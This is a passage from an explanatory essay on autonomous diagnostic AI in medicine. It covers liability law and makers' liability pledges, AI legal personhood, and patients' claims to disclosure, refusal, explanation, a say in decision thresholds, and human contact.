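The national laws will also differ a little. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for easing the burden of proof, according to Eversheds Sutherland. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will be able to order disclosure from outsiders, such as suppliers and the authorities that monitor products. A patient could then learn what the regulator knew, although outsiders can refuse to reveal trade secrets.

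Britain is considering a similar change. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, has proposed treating software and AI as products. Its consultation runs until January 2027, and its final report is due late that year.

The directive doesn't cover careless use by a hospital, which national law still governs. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in February 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back. Italy has gone ahead alone with a September decree that lets people harmed by an AI system ask for evidence, rely on a presumption about causation, and claim directly from the liability insurer.

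### Makers who agree to pay

The AMA wants developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses without waiting for a court to impose it. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a proposal to the AMA, reprints the association's existing policy on this, which is not law. Under the policy, developers "must accept this liability" by holding suitable insurance and writing the commitment into their agreements with users. If someone requires doctors to use an AI system in a way that prevents them from reducing its risks, that person or organisation should be liable instead.

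The maker of IDx-DR had already taken this approach. Michael Abràmoff, its founder, told the AMA that doctors who use the system are in effect outsourcing a medical decision, so the system's creator should be liable for its performance. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, states in a product sheet that it "assumes liability" for the performance of its algorithms. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the arrangement innovative but exceptional.

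This promise resembles the "blank check", except that a company makes it instead of a person. The company knows the software best and can spread the cost of claims across all its customers. It also loses money if the software gets worse, which gives it a reason to keep measuring accuracy after release. But a promise about the algorithm's performance may not cover harm caused by a clinic that tests the wrong patients or fails to pass on a referral. It is also unclear whether every missed case counts as poor performance, since the FDA authorised the software knowing that it would miss some.

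Compensating every patient harmed by a missed finding, whether or not the software was defective, could be expensive. Suppose chest X-ray software misses a significant finding in one of every 400 images it clears, and one in ten of those patients suffers a loss of €100,000. Full compensation would cost €25 per cleared X-ray, which may be more than paying a radiologist to read the image for three or four minutes. This comparison favors the radiologist, however, because hospitals don't compensate every patient whose cancer a careful radiologist misses.

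### Should the machine itself be liable?

Some people have proposed giving AI systems legal personhood, so that a system could own assets, hold insurance and be sued. Pope Leo XIV (2026) opposed this in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech to AI experts on 30 October. He argued that machines are tools and do not experience joy, pain or responsibility. Treating them as legal persons, he said, risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving people who are harmed to confront "a faceless entity" (English wording from Arab News, *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*). He called instead for independent oversight, clear accountability and appropriate remedies for harm.

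Companies are legal persons even though they don't feel joy or pain, so the machine's lack of experience doesn't settle the legal question. The practical part of the Pope's argument is stronger. If our patient had to sue the software, then the people who designed it, bought it and decided not to check its work could avoid being sued. The maker might also give the software few assets, so the patient would win and receive almost nothing.

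The most serious argument for giving robots legal personhood is that it could guarantee compensation. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. If a compulsory insurance fund backed the robot, a patient could claim from it without working out which of the companies involved had made the mistake. This would help when the maker could not be identified or had gone bankrupt.

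A country can set up a compensation fund without making the robot a legal person. The EU's new product liability directive allows national compensation schemes for victims who can't recover their losses because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. A country can also require makers to carry insurance and let patients claim directly from the insurer.

Punishment is another possible reason for holding a machine responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues, against Sparrow, that there can be reasons to punish a sufficiently sophisticated robot. The argument has little bearing on today's diagnostic software, which has no wages to lose and does not fear being switched off. Withdrawing the software from use would protect future patients, but it would no more be a punishment than withdrawing a faulty X-ray machine.

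American proposals to license AI "providers" would let software practise some medicine without making it a legal person, and the law could still hold its maker liable. Tyroch's proposal would have the AMA draft model legislation against such licences. For our patient, a licence would matter less than whether the law named a human or a company to answer for the software's decisions, and whether that party had enough money or insurance to pay for its mistakes.

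## What is a patient owed when no human has looked?

Even if a machine were as accurate as a doctor, a hospital would still owe it to patients to tell them that no person examined the image, to let them ask for a human reading where someone is available, and to give them a person to talk to about the result. It is harder to argue that every patient is owed a doctor's reading, because requiring one would make many people wait longer and leave others with no examination.

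### Must a patient be told?

Ethicists usually hold that doctors must tell patients when they use machine learning. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects this view and answers four arguments for it. He writes about software that assists a doctor, so some of his replies fail when no doctor has looked at the case.

| Argument for telling the patient | Hatherley's reply | Does the reply work if no doctor has looked? |
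|---|---|---|
| The software carries risks, such as bias | Hospitals should fix unsafe software or not use it | Yes |
| Patients can't refuse software they don't know about | A right to refuse every use of machine learning is too broad | Only partly, because a right to refuse a diagnosis made entirely by software is much narrower |
| The information might change a patient's decision | Doctors needn't disclose everything that influences them, such as a half-remembered lecture | No, because the software replaces the doctor's judgment instead of influencing it |
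| The software has built-in values that the patient may not share | A doctor can learn what those values are and discuss them | No, unless a doctor discusses them before the patient relies on the result |

Patients disagree about whether they need to be told when doctors use assistive software. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a study from September 2026, one patient said he wouldn't ask a plumber which tools he used, while another wanted to know if AI had influenced his doctor. A participant in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether surgeons should also need permission for their choice of suture. Both comparisons assume that a professional chose the tool and did the job, and even a patient who doesn't care which tools a doctor uses would want to know if no doctor was involved.

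Hatherley's best point is that disclosure can protect the hospital instead of the patient, because a hospital that has warned patients about its software may feel free to use it badly. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) similarly argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that a patient's consent can't justify using a tool without good evidence that it works. This is a good reason not to substitute disclosure for testing, but a hospital can do both.

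Patients can also use the information. A smoker who knows that only software examined his X-ray has more reason to go back to his doctor if his cough continues. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (2026) adds that patients who know about AI's role can seek a second opinion and report errors that might otherwise go unnoticed. It says that hospitals rarely tell patients when AI has contributed to a finding, although several American health systems now mention AI in their consent forms for scans. Ellertson and Sharp (2025) warn in *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency* that patients who find out later may see the secrecy as disrespectful or self-interested.

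Italian law already requires hospitals to tell patients whenever AI is used in their care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. Elsewhere, the simplest way to tell patients is to label the report itself, as Nash and colleagues propose. A sentence such as "Software examined this X-ray and no radiologist has seen it" would probably inform more people than another paragraph in a consent form, which patients rarely read.

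### May a patient refuse?

The Danish philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm are the best-known defenders of a right to refuse AI diagnosis. They argue that doctors help patients work out what they value, that AI may be biased and hard to understand, and that patients may reasonably fear its effects on society, such as a few companies gaining control of diagnosis.

That last reason is the weakest. Hatherley replies that patients have reasonable worries about many features of health care, such as the way insurers manage it, but have no right to opt out of them all. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) supports the right to refuse but objects that basing it on this reason would require someone to judge whether each patient's ideology or religion was reasonable.

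Patients can refuse treatment for any reason, but this right may not extend to diagnosis by software, because the hospital normally decides how to process their samples. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, a British study, finds it unclear whether a patient could stop a hospital from using AI to analyse a slide of their tissue.

Hatherley also worries about the cost of running two services, one with machine learning and one without. The problem is serious if the right covers every scanner that uses some machine learning. It is much smaller for autonomous triage, because the hospital still needs radiologists to read the images the software flags, and they could also read the images of patients who refuse.

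Letting software clear normal chest X-rays at the hospital in Leiden would save 170 to 310 hours of doctors' time a year, and still about 130 to 230 if a quarter of patients refused. The actual share would probably be lower. In a Scottish survey, a quarter of patients wanted the option to refuse, but not all of them would use it.

Refusing is harder for patients at a family doctor's clinic that has a retinal camera but no eye specialist, because they have to go elsewhere. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (2026) points out that a right to refuse means little without a reasonable alternative. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026), which is about language models, suggests a sensible compromise: clinicians should not penalise a patient for refusing, but the hospital need not maintain a complete parallel service. Someone who prefers a radiologist may therefore have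 to wait as long as the radiologists' other patients do.

A patient could instead receive the software's result and then ask for a second opinion. Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, defend a right to a second opinion but argue that it need not come from a physician. A second program would be cheaper, but different programs can fail on the same cases, so a human reading is probably more useful. This right would cost a hospital less than a right to refuse in advance, because only patients with doubts would use it. Patients would still need to be told that software made the diagnosis, since those who assume a radiologist has read their X-ray have less reason to ask for another reading.

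### Where the 80% and 5% figures come from

Nash and colleagues report that 80% of people in a survey supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. They cite a 2023 article that predates the survey. The figures come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025). J.L. Partners polled 1,021 adults in Great Britain through an online panel between 12 and 15 December 2024. The respondents were members of the public, not patients waiting for a scan, and chose the answer closest to their own view.

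| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The radiologist examines the scan or test, using AI as a tool | 39% |
| AI should work independently, but a doctor should check its results afterwards | 36% |
| Doctors should examine scans and tests without using AI | 13% |
| AI should work independently, without radiologists' input | 5% |
| Don't know | 7% |

The 80% adds up the three answers that involve AI, including the 5%. Respondents were asked which arrangement they preferred, not whether they "supported" AI, so the 5% excludes anyone who would accept autonomous AI but would prefer that a doctor check it.

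In answer to another question in the same poll, about 37% of people said they were comfortable with software that analyses scans "instead of a human radiologist", and 35% were uncomfortable. Far more people will accept autonomous reading of scans than would choose it. Respondents were much more worried about surgery by a machine without a human surgeon (18% comfortable, 59% uncomfortable). People with a long-term illness, who use health care most, were less comfortable with medical AI in general than healthy people (32% compared with 41%).

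Kyeremeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Views on the Use of AI for Chest X-Ray Assessment*, surveyed 175 patients who had come for a chest X-ray in Aberdeen. Of the 163 who answered a question about how the hospital should use AI, 92.6% wanted it as an aid to decisions, 4.9% wanted it used alone and 2.5% did not want it at all. A quarter wanted to be able to opt out, 45% said they did not need this option, and most of the rest were unsure. The patients answered between July and September 2022, more than three years before publication, and nearly half said they knew nothing about AI in health care.

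In an American survey of more than 500 women having routine mammograms, most also wanted AI to assist a radiologist, and only a small minority were comfortable with AI working alone, according to EMJ's *Majority Support AI-Assisted Mammograms, But Few Trust It Alone*. RSNA's *Patients Support AI as Radiologist Backup in Screening Mammography* reports that trust varied with education, racial background and past medical experience.

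Neither British survey asked about autonomous triage or mentioned any trade-off. It would be more useful to ask whether people would prefer an all-clear from software today or from a radiologist in four weeks.

### Is a patient owed an explanation?

A patient can ask a doctor, "Why do you think I have this disease and not another?" If a neural network made the diagnosis, it may be that nobody knows exactly how. Many ethicists consider this a reason not to use such software.

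The philosopher Alex John London replies that medicine has never met this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the plausible theory that this would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials later showed the theory was wrong. London therefore cares more about whether a tool works than whether anyone can explain it. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because patients may die if doctors choose a simpler model that is less accurate.

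The strongest reply is that understanding a model can reveal a mistake that an accuracy test misses. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. Asthma patients did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Software that used these scores to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them.

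London answers that the network's prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. He would allow software to do only the specific task on which researchers have tested it. His argument is convincing, but it sets a high standard. He also wants trials that compare software with ordinary care and measure results that matter to patients, and the review of 1,357 authorised AI devices found such trials for only three. Researchers tested whether aspirin and lithium improved patients' symptoms, but they have usually tested only whether diagnostic software gave the right answers.

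The case for explanation is also stronger when software works alone, because no doctor is there to notice an absurd answer. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, finds the case against unexplained software convincing for autonomous systems but not for all medical AI. One possible remedy is an approximate explanation added afterwards, such as a map of the image areas that most affected the result. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximations can make doctors working with AI more accurate. They would help much less if no doctor looked at them.

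How much explanation a patient needs also depends on the result. A specialist can examine a patient who tests positive and give the reasons for the result, but after a negative result there is little to explain except that the software found nothing above its threshold. It would be more useful to tell the patient which diseases the software looked for, how often it misses them, and which symptoms are reason to come back.

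### Who decides how many misses are acceptable?

Suppose a program correctly estimates the probability *p* that a patient has a disease. Let *M* stand for how bad it is to miss the disease and *F* for how bad a false alarm is. The program should flag the patient if:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

This is the same as flagging everyone whose probability is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). Setting the threshold at 2% therefore means counting a missed case as 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

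Patients may disagree with whoever set the threshold, and a single threshold can't suit all of them. Imagine two women, each with a 4% chance of cancer. One watched her mother die of it and considers a missed cancer 50 times as bad as a false alarm. That implies a threshold of about 2%, so she would want the software to flag her. The other once had a serious infection after an unnecessary biopsy. She considers a miss only ten times as bad, which implies a threshold of about 9%, so she would rather not have more tests.

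Birch, Creel and colleagues argue in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (2022) that built-in thresholds are ethically problematic for this reason. Kathleen Creel told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that AI should be flexible enough to fit a patient's own view of risk.

Hatherley responds that doctors have thresholds too, which vary between doctors and which patients seldom hear about. But a doctor can adjust the threshold to the patient, while software that works alone usually applies the same one to everyone. A better objection to letting patients choose freely is that false alarms also affect other people. If everyone chose a very low threshold, unnecessary appointments would delay specialist care for patients who were ill.

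The company that sells the software shouldn't decide alone how to balance missed cases against false alarms, since it gains if the software appears to save more work. A screening programme could set the threshold with patients' help and publish how many false alarms it accepts to avoid one missed case. It could also tell people when their scores are borderline and let them decide whether to have another test. This would give patients a choice in the cases where their values matter most, without sending everyone to a specialist.

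Treatment software can have built-in values as well. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. According to Hatherley, it favoured treatments likely to lengthen life over those that would best preserve its quality. McDougall warns that if such priorities are fixed and hidden, medicine could return to paternalism, with a computer instead of a doctor deciding what is best. She also thinks a well-designed program could help by adjusting its recommendations to each patient's stated goals.

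Di Nucci (2019), in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, objects that McDougall confuses giving advice with making a decision. This is a good defence of Watson, since a doctor and patient could reject its recommendation, but it doesn't apply to a machine that acts on its own answer. An automated insulin pump, for example, has to balance the risks of high and low glucose each time it sets a dose. But a clinician can adjust the pump's settings to suit the patient, so a machine can act alone without imposing the same priorities on everyone.

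### Can a patient trust a machine?

Hatherley argued in 2020 that medical AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. We rely on a lift to work, but we trust a doctor partly because we believe the doctor cares about what happens to us. Software has no motives or intentions, so on this view, a patient who "trusts" it is mistaken.

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, gives the best reply to the complaint that software isn't trustworthy. He essentially argues that this doesn't matter, because patients mostly want accurate and consistent results, and he compares the complaint to objecting that a vintage sports car doesn't love you back. He also points out that some philosophers define trust more loosely, as believing that something will do what it is supposed to do, and people can trust a machine in that sense.

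Mainz is right that software doesn't need good intentions to read an X-ray. But patients can't check the software's reliability themselves, so they have to trust the people who tested it, bought it and still monitor it. If a hospital stops re-reading samples of the X-rays the software has cleared, it has let its patients down, even if the software is working perfectly.

Some people also value being examined by a person. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, ask what care looks like "when one is dealing with data as much as people". *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that a visit to an eye specialist can include a handshake, a conversation, and an explanation while the images are still on the screen, as well as a diagnosis. With autonomous screening, the 85–90% of patients who test negative may never meet a specialist.

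This objection is much stronger for eye examinations than for X-rays or mammograms. Most patients never meet the radiologist who reads their scan, so they lose no conversation if software reads it instead. Many people who have the retinal test at a family doctor's clinic would not otherwise have seen a specialist, and they still meet the assistant who takes the photographs. The loss mainly affects people who used to have a full eye examination and now get a photograph and a printed report.

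A patient who is frightened or confused by a result needs someone to talk to, whether or not that person read the image. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* mentions a proposed European charter that would give patients a right to "meaningful human contact". For someone with suspected cancer, that should mean hearing the news from a person who can answer questions and arrange the next test.

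### Who pays for insisting on a doctor?

For many patients, the alternative to a machine is no examination, or one that comes too late. If a government banned IDx-DR because no doctor reads the photographs, it would spare patients the software's mistakes. But a right to a doctor's reading wouldn't help patients who can't get one, and they would lose the chance of having their disease found.

Delay can also harm people who do have access to a doctor, because a tumour on an unread X-ray can keep growing while they wait. Kyeremeh and colleagues report that over 700,000 scans and X-rays in England's health service missed the 28-day reporting target in 2022–23, 31% more than the year before. If software cleared some of the normal images, those patients could stop worrying sooner and radiologists could get to the other images faster. Faster reading doesn't always bring faster treatment, however,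 as the British trial of chest X-ray prioritisation found.

People who insist on a doctor usually have access to one. Respondents to the British surveys could use a national health service, but someone with diabetes who lives hundreds of kilometres from an eye specialist might answer differently. If the software is accurate enough, a rule that protects the respondents' preference for a doctor could cause people who live far from a specialist to lose their sight.

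The best reply is that "better than nothing" is too low a standard. A government that could afford to train more eye specialists might buy software instead, then defend the purchase by citing the shortage it had chosen not to fix. Comparing the software with no examination is fair for a patient who needs a test this year, but over ten years it is fairer to compare it with the care the government could have provided for the same money.

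### A lower tier for the poor?

Machine-only care could become the standard for poor patients while richer ones get both software and a specialist. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* warns that AI may affect people differently depending on the care they already have. It also argues that frontline clinicians and patients bear the risks when the software fails, while developers and the institutions that use it get the savings and profits.

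Having a doctor also read the image may not be richer patients' main advantage, because in many experiments doctors using AI were no more accurate than the AI alone. Poor patients are more likely to suffer from a worse camera, from software that researchers never tested on people like them, or from having no doctor who knows their history. They may also have trouble reaching a specialist after a positive result, as did most patients who needed one in the Tanzanian trial. If nobody can treat the disease, an accurate test does little more than tell patients they have it.

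A two-tier system could also develop inside one hospital. If the hospital charged extra for a radiologist's reading, only patients who could pay would be able to refuse the software. It would be fairer to offer human readings free to anyone who had a medical reason or a serious objection, even if they had to wait.

Patients who already have good care could also lose something. If a screening programme stops having radiologists read some mammograms, the women it invites can reasonably ask what they will get in return, such as faster results or more money for treatment. This question doesn't arise when a clinic offers an eye test where there was none, because its patients lose nothing.
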